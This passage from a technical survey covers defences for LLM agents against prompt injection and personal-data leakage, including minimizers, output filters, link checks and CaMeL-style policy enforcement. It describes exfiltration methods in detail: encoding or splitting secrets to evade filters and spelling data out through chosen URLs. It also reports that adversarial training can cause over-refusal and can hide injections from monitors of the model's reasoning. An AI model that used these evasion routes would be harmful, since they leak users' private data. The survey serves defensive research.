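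An attack can also disrupt a task without achieving the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the SecOPD model completed 79.8% of user tasks under attack, compared with 90.7% for Meta-SecAlign. In the Slack scenarios, the SecOPD model completed 50.5%, while the undefended model completed 72.4%. The clinic assistant could similarly keep the insurance document private but fail to get the user an appointment.

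Adversarial training may also cause over-refusal, where the model learns to refuse legitimate requests because refusing is the safest way to earn a reward. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for advancing the user's task, the share of tasks completed safely under attack fell from 83% to 49%. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's resistance did not come from refusing more requests or from reduced ability, but its announcement gives no figures for this.

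SecOPD may also make attacks harder to detect by monitoring the model's reasoning. The model learns to reason as if the injection were absent, so its reasoning no longer mentions that the email contained one.

The hardest drawback of adversarial training to measure is that the model may fail against attacks unlike those it was trained on. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training with images and with attacks spread over several messages. Training a model to ignore planted instructions also does little against false information or oversharing, since neither involves such instructions.

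## Limiting the personal data an agent passes on

An agent that ignores every planted instruction can still disclose too much personal data, for example by pasting a whole referral letter into a booking form. To prevent this, it needs a way to decide what each recipient may know. Most recent research bases that decision on contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and what is appropriate depends partly on the recipient. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which people expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

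### Contextual integrity in a booking form

A flow of information has a sender, a recipient, a subject (the person the information is about), a type of information and a condition of transfer, such as confidentiality. The flow is proper if it fits the norms of its setting, and changing any one of these five elements can change whether it does. In an example from *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an agent writes to John's manager after finding in John's calendar that he is talking to other employers. The agent should leave that out, but mentioning it would be acceptable if it came from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended.

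When the clinic assistant fills in the form, the sender is the assistant, the subject is the user and the recipient is the booking service, a separate company from the clinic. Suppose the condition is that the service uses the data only to arrange the appointment. Many patients would probably accept these answers:

| Field | Send to the booking service? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | The clinic has to know who is coming. |
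| Date of birth | Yes | It distinguishes patients with the same name. |
| Insurance number | Usually not | The clinic can ask for it when it bills. The answer changes if the service checks coverage before confirming. |
| Diagnosis | No | The doctor disclosed it for treatment. If a specialist needs the reason for referral, the letter can go straight to the clinic. |
| Home address | Disputed | The clinic may want it for its records, but reserving a time doesn't require it. |

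Data minimization is a simpler rule that allows a recipient only the data the task needs. It usually leads to the same decisions, but the two rules can conflict. If the booking service makes the diagnosis a required field, the task needs the diagnosis, even though the service may have no good reason to ask for it.

### Selecting data before the agent acts

A caller can also invent a reason to need personal data, which *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) calls context hijacking. In the paper's example, a restaurant taking a booking asks for the diner's age and claims an emergency justifies the question. Such requests are harder to refuse than requests for a secret the agent must never share, because the agent should disclose the same data in some settings and the attacker only has to imitate one.

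AirGapAgent divides the work between two LLMs:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a table or a doctor's appointment.
2. The first LLM, called the minimizer, reads the task, the user's data and a general privacy directive, such as to share only what the goal requires. It decides field by field what the agent may disclose.
3. The second LLM receives only the approved fields and talks to the outside party.
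4. If the outside party asks for anything else, the agent can refer the request to the user, who decides whether to release that field.

The minimizer computes *U*_min = *M*(*t*, *U*) from the task *t* and the user's data *U*. The second LLM then uses *t* and *U*_min to answer the outsider's question *q*. Since *q* is not an input to *M*, the outsider cannot change what the minimizer releases by putting an invented reason in the question.

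Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on eight tasks and 20 fictional users, each with 26 data fields. Each question asked for one field. In the attacks, an LLM added an invented reason for asking. The table covers the 20 fields and six tasks where the right answer was clearest. It shows what percentage of appropriate data the agent shared and what percentage of private data it protected.

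| Model and design | Shared, plain question | Protected, plain question | Shared, invented reason | Protected, invented reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, single LLM | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, single LLM | 79.6% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 86.8% |

With Gemini Ultra, the protection reduced useful answers by about ten points. Gemini Ultra also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share, which probably favoured it. These results came from multiple-choice questions, and they were weaker when the agent had to answer in its own words. In that setting, on the full set of fields and tasks, AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra protected 84.2% of private data against invented reasons, compared with 31.3% for the single LLM.

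Each conversation consisted of one question and one answer, so the experiment doesn't show what a caller could extract over many turns. The design also assumes the user's data is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a list of fields but not for a mailbox, where the minimizer would read emails from strangers along with letters from the user's doctor.

AgentSandbox adds barriers around a minimizer. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it creates a short-lived agent, which gets its data through the minimizer and disappears when the task ends, along with any injection it has picked up. A firewall checks everything that passes between the short-lived agent and the outside world, and a response filter checks the result before the persistent agent receives it. The sharing policy adjusts based on how well it balances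 task completion against disclosure, but the firewall's rules are fixed, so they still apply if the policy learns something wrong.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* reports a test of AgentSandbox with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Averaged over four settings, the attack success rate fell from 44.35% to 4.34%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.8% to 82.0%. The paper's text gives the undefended attack success rate as 58.84%, but its table lists that figure as the average share of tasks completed under attack. The test used a single static injection attack. The minimizer's main purpose is to hold back unnecessary data, but the test did not measure how much it held back.

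### Redaction, access rules and encryption

Redaction removes or blurs parts of a text or screen. *Minim* (2026) describes a program on the user's device that scores each element of a screen for how sensitive it is and how necessary it is to the current task. The program then keeps the element, replaces it with something more general or removes it. Removed elements never reach the company that runs the model, so this method also helps prevent leaks between the agent and its AI provider, like those in the Cybernews experiment.

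Software can also replace a value with a placeholder and restore it later. The clinic assistant's software could do this with the insurance number, keeping the real number in a local table and putting it back once the model has written the tool call. The model can then fill in the right box without seeing the number. But if the stranger's email induces the model to write the placeholder in a reply, the software might insert the real number and send it. The software should therefore restore the number only for approved recipients. Placeholders also fail when the model has to use the value, for example to work out from a date of birth whether the user is old enough for a vaccine.

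Access control lets a program use certain data and blocks the rest. It is predictable, and persuasive wording can't change what it allows. But permission to read a mailbox covers every email in it, and Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that developers can't write rules for every combination of data and context. Access control suits clear cases, such as keeping saved passwords away from a booking tool.

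Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading data in transit, but it doesn't protect the data from its recipient. If an assistant sends an insurance document to a stranger over an encrypted connection, the stranger can still read it. Current standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other have a similar limit. According to *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, they mainly cover matters such as authentication and network transport, and pay less attention to manipulation of the agent.

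Differential privacy, a common protection for training data, addresses a different leak. A training method *T* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

P[*T*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · P[*T*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Differentially private training with a small ε produces nearly the same range of models whether or not a given patient's record was in the data, so the model can reveal little about that patient. It doesn't protect the referral letter of the clinic assistant's user, because the letter is in the prompt and the model can copy it. Adding noise to the user's data would change what the agent discloses, but a booking with a randomly altered date of birth would be useless.

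### What models say and what they do

A model can correctly classify a disclosure as a privacy violation and still disclose the information when it writes a message. Shao and colleagues collected 493 situations in which sharing a piece of information would violate a privacy norm, drawing on US regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowd workers. They expanded each situation into a story and a record of an agent's tool calls that stopped just before the final message. They asked models to classify the sharing as acceptable or not and, in a separate test, to write that message.

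GPT-4 answered correctly 97.57% of the time but leaked the information in 26.37% of its messages. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 99.80% and 38.34%. Instructing GPT-4 to protect privacy lowered its leakage rate only to 24.54%. Because withholding data can make messages less useful, Shao and colleagues also scored helpfulness. Among GPT-4's helpful messages, 27.23% leaked without the instruction and 25.68% with it. The study deliberately used worst-case situations, so these rates do not represent everyday use.

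*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and the coding platform GitLab. Each task came with a chat, email or note containing useful information and an irrelevant private fact. In one task, the agent had to comment on a code change using a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The privacy score is the percentage of cases without a leak. The privacy prompt explained what was sensitive and included worked examples.

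| Agent's model | Privacy score when asked | Privacy score when acting | Acting, with privacy prompt | Tasks completed, without and with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 63.8% | 91.5% | 45.5%, 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 54.1% | 82.1% | 34.1%, 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 74.8% | 89.4% | 48.0%, 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 74.8% | 88.2% | 92.3% | 33.3%, 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 40.2%, 38.6% |
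| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not given | 90.2% | 93.5% | 35.0%, 30.9% |

Zharmagambetov and colleagues concluded that asking a model about privacy overestimates how well it behaves as an agent. However, the "acting" scores in their comparison are identical to the task-completion rates in their main results, apparently by mistake. Judged by the privacy scores in the main results, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still behaved much worse than their answers suggested, GPT-4 Turbo only slightly worse, and both Llama models better. An agent that fails before reaching a form can't leak data into it, but this doesn't fully explain the Llama results, since GPT-4o mini completed about as few tasks and leaked far more. Asking a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent, because it can overestimate or underestimate how well the agent behaves.

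The privacy prompt helped most with forum posts. Before Zharmagambetov and colleagues added it, at least one model leaked data in 89 of the 96 posting tasks, and afterwards in 18. The prompt did not reduce leaks in GitLab comments. The researchers also tried having GPT-4o filter the user's text before the task began, but the results were unsatisfactory. This filter did much the same job as AirGapAgent's minimizer, but on long conversations instead of labelled fields. This suggests that minimizers will work less well on real mailboxes than on AirGapAgent's test data.

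### Leakage from newer agents

Newer agents complete far more tasks but still leak protected data. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents on 936 office and personal tasks involving applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The agents completed 93.8% to 99.3% of the tasks and leaked protected data in 32.5% to 94.4%. In one case, a personnel officer asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra sent details from a background check to the hiring manager.

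Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest leakage rate, 32.5%, and completed 97.1% of tasks. The same model had a leakage rate of 43.6% in OpenClaw, another agent program, so the surrounding software also affects leakage. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99.0% of tasks but had a leakage rate of 94.4%. Results also varied between runs. When each task was attempted five times, the Claude Code agent leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks.

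On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They were better at protecting data that looks sensitive in any context than data whose sensitivity depends on who receives it. Contextual integrity is meant to handle the second kind.

These percentages come from a stress test. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage unnecessary detail, for instance by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. They then kept only the tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. The results are useful for comparing agents but of little use for estimating how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

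*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) tested how often agents leak personal data when they perform several tasks for the same user. The benchmark contains 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Six unprotected models avoided leaks on 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks but on only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Independent errors would produce roughly this drop, since an agent with an 89.5% chance of avoiding a leak on each task would complete six tasks without a leak 51% of the time.

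PrivacyFlow is a defence that makes a plan before the agent acts. It traces the source of each piece of data and the purpose of sending it, then simulates what the recipient could infer. Depending on the risk, it reduces the data, blocks the plan or asks the user. This raised the share of sequences without a leak by between 22.1 and 55.2 percentage points and preserved most of the agents' usefulness. A simple privacy instruction changed the share of individual tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 points, sometimes for the worse.

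A system can also reduce the data in a tool call after the model writes the call. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that agents put an average of 5.88 sensitive items into each call, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Its method rewrites the call's contents, and every task still worked in the developers' own test. A checker based on contextual integrity exposed slightly less data, but only 3% of tasks still worked. *CI-Work* (2026) found a milder conflict between completing tasks and protecting data in office work, where passing on more necessary information was correlated with leaking more sensitive information (a correlation of 0.40).

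### Other people's data

A mailbox also contains information about people who never agreed to have an agent read about them. The clinic assistant's user can consent to sharing their own diagnosis, but not a friend's diagnosis mentioned in an email. A minimizer that works from the user's profile has no field for the friend's illness. To protect the friend, the minimizer would need to identify whom each passage is about as well as what type of information it contains.

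In a pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent was asked to share volunteers' details and told a food bank coordinator about someone's recovery from addiction. When asked to schedule a meeting at which an employee would lose their job, the agent told that employee about a covert investigation. The study found 87 privacy failures across 240 tasks. In 67 of them, the agent had done what the user asked, so the user might never notice the leak.

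An agent can leak personal data by choosing the wrong channel. A sentence that is harmless when sent to one person can cause a leak if the agent puts it in a group thread or a calendar entry that others can read. Recipient checks therefore need the full list of people who will see the message.

### Where minimization fails

The minimizer has to infer from the user's description which data a task needs. When Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced specific task descriptions with general ones that named only a domain, such as health care or recommendations, the average share of private data that AirGapAgent protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For movie recommendations it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%, while for doctor's appointments it stayed at 100%. Real requests are often as vague as the general descriptions.

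Giving an agent too little data can also cause leaks. *GapLeak* (2026) found that when web agents lacked information a site demanded, they searched for it in sources they were not authorised to use, and manipulated instructions on the site then led them to submit what they found. Telling the agents to use only what they needed reduced the leaks only partly and made them fail more tasks. A check just before submission prevented most of the unauthorised disclosure without further reducing task completion. A minimizer therefore works better when the agent technically cannot access the withheld data and can ask the user for what is missing.

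Fields that are harmless alone can reveal private information in combination. An email address often contains a person's name, and a recipient may guess their gender or ethnicity from it. In AirGapAgent's test with invented reasons, the minimizer removed the user's gender in 73% of the cases where it was private, but the agent declined to state it in only 39%. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that the model could infer it from other fields. Similarly, if the clinic in the booking example treats only cancer patients, the appointment itself suggests the diagnosis to the booking service, even if the form omits it. PrivacyFlow's simulation of the recipient is meant to catch such inferences, but it relies on assumptions about what the recipient already knows.

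People also disagree about the norms. Under the labels in AirGapAgent's test, the agent may never share a home address, even with a doctor's office, but may tell a job interviewer about holiday preferences. Shao and colleagues covered only US norms and accepted a situation as sensitive if two of three annotators agreed. Guo and colleagues had an LLM judge each item as a strict, moderate and relaxed person would, and kept only the items that all three wanted to protect. This filtering makes the scores easier to defend but removes disputed cases, such as sharing a home address with a doctor's office.

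An agent can leave disputed cases to the user. Staab and colleagues found that letting PrivacyFlow ask questions when it was uncertain could help it complete more authorised tasks, but the user had to make more decisions.

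## Checking what the agent sends out

The clinic assistant may need the user's insurance document for one task but have to withhold it from a stranger during another. Minimization can't remove the risk of a leak in that case, so an agent also needs a check after the model writes its output and before other software acts on it. The check only has to establish what is being sent and who will receive it, regardless of how an attacker persuaded the model.

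### The exits

Data can leave an agent by several routes, and different software controls each one.

| Exit | How the data leaves | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | The model writes private data into an answer to someone who should not have it. | The agent's software, before it delivers the reply |
| Links and images in the reply | The data is part of a web address, which the reader's software requests to show a picture or preview. | The app that displays the reply, or the software that posts it there |
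| Web requests | A tool opens an address containing the data, or types the data into a form. | The tool or browser, or a network filter where the request originates |
| Messages | The agent emails or posts the data. | The mail or chat tool |
| Shared files | The agent writes the data to a document or calendar that others can read. | The tool that writes it, and the storage service's access settings |

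Images are the least obvious way for data to leak. If the assistant's reply includes an image whose address ends in the user's insurance number, the app requests the image and the number appears in the logs of the server that hosts it. The security company PromptArmor (unrelated to the method of that name) pointed out that links can also leak data without a click, because chat apps such as Slack and Telegram request a link to show a preview. Willison (2024) noted that the software that posts a message to Slack can turn the preview off.

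A block has to cover every program that displays the text. In another case that PromptArmor described, an LLM judge blocked a reply containing a malicious image, and the application never showed it. But OpenAI's log viewer, which developers use to inspect such replies, displayed the image, and the request for it sent a customer's identity and financial data to the attacker.

Where an agent runs affects who can block its web requests. Radware's *ShadowLeak* described an email that made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data directly from OpenAI's servers. The user's employer could not have blocked the request, because it never crossed the employer's network. The Atlas agent, by contrast, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Software on the user's side could in principle intervene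 there.

Checking only the agent's reply misses most leaks through tools. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running a small Qwen model to summarise web pages with planted instructions. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 88% of 480 runs, and in 95% of those cases its reply looked harmless. The setup favoured the attacker because the secret was in the prompt and the system prompt contained no warning.

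### Matching known secrets

The simplest output check compares outgoing text with a list of secrets. Deep and colleagues included one in their test of nine defence configurations. Their filter was ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing a passage from the system prompt, which held the three secrets.

The attacking program kept and rewrote the five best of each round's ten messages, and also tried new approaches from a library of more than 40. After more than 20,000 attacks in total, every defence that relied on the model had broken. Most had looked much better in short tests. The sandwich defence had a leak rate of 0.4% after 25 rounds and 3.8% after 277, when it broke. Long stretches with almost no disclosure ended in a single round that revealed nearly everything.

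The output filter leaked nothing, whether used alone or with the other defences. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in this stress test, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

The filter held because the software knew the secrets in advance and compared each reply with them, a check that the wording of an attacker's request could not change. The scoring also contributed to the perfect result. It counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the system prompt. The filter blocked all of these, so any leak that got past it would not have been counted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss reworded and encoded secrets. On other configurations, they also saw attacks that got the model to use a secret without stating it, and attacks that revealed information through what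 it refused to say.

Exact matching is still a good defence against accidental or unsophisticated leaks of passwords and access keys. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping such secrets out of the prompt where possible. If the mail tool holds the password and the model only calls the tool to send an email, the model has no password to reveal.

### Encoded and split secrets

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested what happens when the model disguises a secret before sending it. They gave an agent running GPT-4o a fake access token and asked it to summarise a web page, which told it to send the token out in a particular form. One check looked for the exact token in requests to any site except a trusted one. A second check reversed several common encodings before looking for the token. The table shows how often the token got out in 20 trials per form.

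| Form of the token | No check | Exact match | Match after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Exact matching stopped only the plain token. The second check stopped every form its developers had anticipated but missed ROT13, which they had deliberately left out. They could add it, but the attacker could then choose another encoding. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly produced five of the six encodings Rahman and Kim tried.

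An attacker can also split a secret across several requests. When Lan and colleagues had the agent send a key in four pieces, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. On average across their results, 77% of split attacks reached the attacker's server at all, compared with 99% of unsplit attacks. To catch the pieces, a filter has to store earlier requests and examine them together.

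Personal data is harder to match than a token, even when nobody disguises it. The assistant's software could list the user's insurance number and date of birth, but people write dates in many formats, and no list would include a friend's illness mentioned in an email. A list also can't determine who may receive an item. The insurer needs the insurance number, and a filter that blocked every mention of "diabetes" would stop the user from writing to their own doctor about it. Rahman and Kim's check raised no false alarms, but they caution that this means little because their token had no legitimate use in the task and never occurred in ordinary text.

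### Patterns and model-based checks

Pattern matching finds types of data instead of known values. A payment card number has a standard length and a final digit calculated from the others, so software can recognise a number that isn't on any list. Patterns work for account numbers and access keys but not for a diagnosis, and encoding the data defeats them as easily as it defeats exact matching.

Some filters look for randomness instead. Lan and colleagues tested one that blocked any value in a web address with more than ten characters and a Shannon entropy above 4 bits per character. Entropy measures how varied a string's characters are, and equals −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the frequency of each distinct character. A string of digits can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so this filter would never flag a card number or a date of birth. It would also pass the sample key the paper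 uses to illustrate splitting, whose entropy works out at about 3.85 bits.

Lan and colleagues nevertheless reported no leaks in 30 runs with this filter. But the agent never tried to send data in those runs, although it tried in every run without a defence. They suggest that the model avoided random-looking values when the filter was active. The filter acts after the model has written its request, so it is unclear why it would change what the model writes, and the result is weak evidence for entropy checks.

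A model-based check can judge meaning. It could recognise that "she needs somewhere to store her insulin" reveals a diagnosis, and it could take the recipient into account. But it can make mistakes, and an attacker may have chosen some of the wording it reads. Deep and colleagues suggest running such a check alongside exact matching and keeping it out of the user's reach. None of their nine configurations included one, so their results don't show how well it would work.

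Another option is to rewrite outgoing text. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes removing invisible characters, standardising spaces and the order of data fields, and then having a model rephrase the message. This destroys data hidden in the formatting or word choice. But if the message openly states a diagnosis, a faithful rephrasing will state it too.

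### Limits on addresses

A module that restricts where an agent can send data doesn't have to recognise which data is sensitive. Rahman and Kim's list of permitted sites stopped every attack, however the data was encoded, because the attacker's site wasn't on it. In the test by Lan and colleagues, a similar list blocked all 30 attempts, while a warning in the system prompt still let two-thirds of attacks through. These results follow almost by definition, and they apply only where developers can list every legitimate destination, as they can for a booking tool that contacts one service but not for a research assistant that browses the web.

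Large lists of reputable sites can also fail because many of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Tenable (2025) found that ChatGPT's link check at the time accepted bing.com addresses that forwarded to other websites, including an attacker's.

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a check on the whole address instead of the site:

1. A crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, records addresses that are public on the web.
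2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in that record.
3. If it finds one, the agent opens the address.
4. If it doesn't, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning before the address opens.

An address the model has just built from the user's insurance number is very unlikely to be in the record, so the check protects against leaking data through the address itself. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The check also does not stop an agent from typing private data into a form on a public page.

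The check also has to run wherever the product opens addresses. The security researcher Johann Rehberger recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI's earlier link check was missing from its macOS and iOS apps. He called the new version a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

### How much a choice of address can reveal

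An agent that can open only fixed addresses can still leak information through its choice among them. Each choice among *n* addresses can carry up to log₂ *n* bits, so a sequence of *r* choices can carry up to *r* · log₂ *n* bits if the attacker can see which addresses the agent opened and in what order.

Suppose the assistant can open any of 32 public pages on a blog that the attacker owns. Each visit carries up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits. An eight-digit insurance number has 100 million possible values, or about 26.6 bits, so six visits can reveal it. One visit is enough to reveal which of 32 illnesses the user has.

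Radware's *ZombieAgent* described a real attack of this kind. ChatGPT had begun refusing to add data to an address, so the researchers gave it 37 ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT then spelled out private data by opening the address for each character in turn. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, Radware reported the flaw in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. The newer check requires the addresses to be in OpenAI's record already, but Embrace The Red noted that a larger website or blog probably has 36 suitable pages in that record, and that an attacker could use thousands.

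Rehberger suggested preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session. This would break a simple letter-by-letter code, but it barely reduces the theoretical limit on how much data can leak. Six different pages chosen in order from 32 still give about 652 million sequences, more than enough for the insurance number. If the requests arrive out of order, only 906,192 combinations remain, which is too few. Limiting the number of requests restricts leaks more directly. ChatGPT once opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited an attack in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) to ten characters per prompt.

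The formula gives an upper limit, and agents reveal less in practice because they make errors. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offered agents several references on an attacker's site and inferred what the user was researching from the one each agent opened. The inference was right 93.8% of the time with four references and 50% with 16. If the errors were spread evenly, each visit revealed about 1.6 bits with four references and 1.0 with 16, so the longer list revealed less.

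Their full attack, SNOOP, therefore uses a series of increasingly narrow questions. In a test on 500 user questions, it needed about 6.5 pages per user question. Where the agent's visits could be decoded, SNOOP recovered the main concepts with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means it found every concept and invented none. Four existing defences, including spotlighting and a filter on tool traffic, changed the score by less than 0.03 because no request contained private text. SNOOP creates its pages during the attack, so OpenAI's link check might block many of the visits, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

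One proposed defense breaks the connection between the private data and the pages the agent visits. The agent's software downloads a fixed number of pages without using the private context, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. This reduced SNOOP's score to 0.39 without extra model calls.

A module can also limit how much information an agent could leak to each destination over time. In Metere's design, the module estimates how many bits each outgoing message could hide and deducts them from the destination's allowance, which refills slowly. When the allowance runs out, the module delays or blocks suspicious messages. Some leakage always remains possible, because an agent that can choose whether to send a message can always convey one bit. A slow enough rate therefore protects a long access key much better than the answer to a yes-or-no question about someone's health, which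 takes only one bit to leak.

The strongest protection is to permit only addresses whose traffic the attacker can't observe. If the assistant can contact only the user's clinic and insurer, the attacker can't learn anything from which one it contacts unless the clinic or insurer reveals it.

### Asking the user

When the software can't decide whether to send something, it can ask the user first. Some agents skip this step. *Takedown* (2025) examined coding agents and found that one could fetch web pages without approval, which let an attacker extract whatever was in the agent's context, including open files.

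OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a more selective safeguard in ChatGPT called Safe Url. When it detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI also uses it for page visits in Atlas and searches in Deep Research.

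Asking the user to approve every request would remove much of the benefit of an agent. Lan and colleagues add that users usually can't judge whether a request labelled as a connection test is genuine. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms lead people to click through without thinking.

Whether the user catches a leak also depends on what the approval request shows. A message that reads "Send insurance document to this address?" names the file and the recipient, so the clinic assistant's user could recognise the stranger's address as wrong. In an attack like ZombieAgent, each request would show an ordinary-looking link that differs from the last by one character. The user would have to notice the sequence to realise that the links they approved spelled out their name.

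## Rules on tool calls enforced outside the model

A list of permitted addresses works without detecting attacks, because it limits what the agent can do once an attack has succeeded. Software outside the model can apply the same idea to every tool call, checking each against a set of rules and blocking those that break them, whatever the model has read. Narisetty and colleagues treat prompt injection in agents as a problem of authorisation, since a misled agent, unlike a misled chatbot, can send files or move money.

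### Three older principles

These designs borrow from computer security of the 1970s. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, J. P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks access against a policy. It has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. For the clinic assistant, a monitor that checked outgoing email but not calendar invitations would fail the first requirement, because an invitation can also carry text to a stranger.

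Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, which says that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. It limits actions in the same way that data minimization limits data. An agent booking an appointment needs permission to search the mailbox, read the calendar and submit a form, but not to send email.

Biba's integrity model, from 1977, gives every program, data item and action a level of trust. In the version that suits agents, a program *s* that reads an item *o* drops to the lower of the two levels:

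level(*s*) ← min(level(*s*), level(*o*)).

The program may then trigger an action *a* only if level(*s*) ≥ level(*a*). With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, the assistant starts at 1 and drops to 0 when it reads the stranger's email. Sending a document requires level 1, so the monitor blocks it without having to detect whether the email contained an attack.

However, the assistant can no longer submit the booking form either. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied such rules to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. They counted no successful attacks in AgentDojo, but when there was no attack, the average share of tasks completed fell from 84% to 42%. Later designs try to recover some of that loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

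### Two models

Willison proposed such a design in 2023, under the name Dual LLM:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls. It never reads emails or web pages.
2. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. If the task needs something from the text, the software passes it to a quarantined model, which can read it but has no tools.
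4. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in another variable. The privileged model can use that variable in a tool call without seeing what it contains.

Even if the stranger's email took full control of the quarantined model, that model could not send anything, but it could return a false answer. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a payment that follows the steps the user intended but uses an account number supplied by the attacker. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also notes that separating the models protects the sequence of actions but not necessarily the data used in them.

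### The planted email in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds protection for the data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

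The clinic booking would run as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program. It searches the mailbox for the referral letter, extracts the clinic's name, finds a free slot in the calendar and submits the form.
2. The mailbox search returns the doctor's letter and the stranger's email. The interpreter labels each with its source.
3. The quarantined model reads both to find the clinic's name. If it obeys the stranger, it might return a request to forward the insurance document instead.
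4. The interpreter stores that sentence as the clinic's name and moves to the next line.
5. No line in the program sends an email, so the document stays where it is. The booking may fail, because the name on the form is nonsense.

Here the fixed program stops the forwarding, and the policy has nothing to do. The policy matters when the user's own task involves sending the document. Say the user asks the assistant to email it to the address in the clinic's latest message, and the quarantined model picks the stranger's address by mistake. The program now does contain a line that sends the document, and the interpreter checks these labels before running it:

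| Argument | Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The stranger's address | The stranger's email | Anyone |
| Attachment | The insurance document | The user's files | The user, the clinic and the insurer |

A policy that requires the recipient to be one of the attachment's permitted readers denies the call. A policy that requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source would also deny it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally models a similar case, in which an address extracted from an email remains untrusted wherever the program uses it. But the clinic's real address also arrived by email, so the second policy would block the legitimate message unless the user confirmed it.

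An agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

### FIDES and the labels on a conversation

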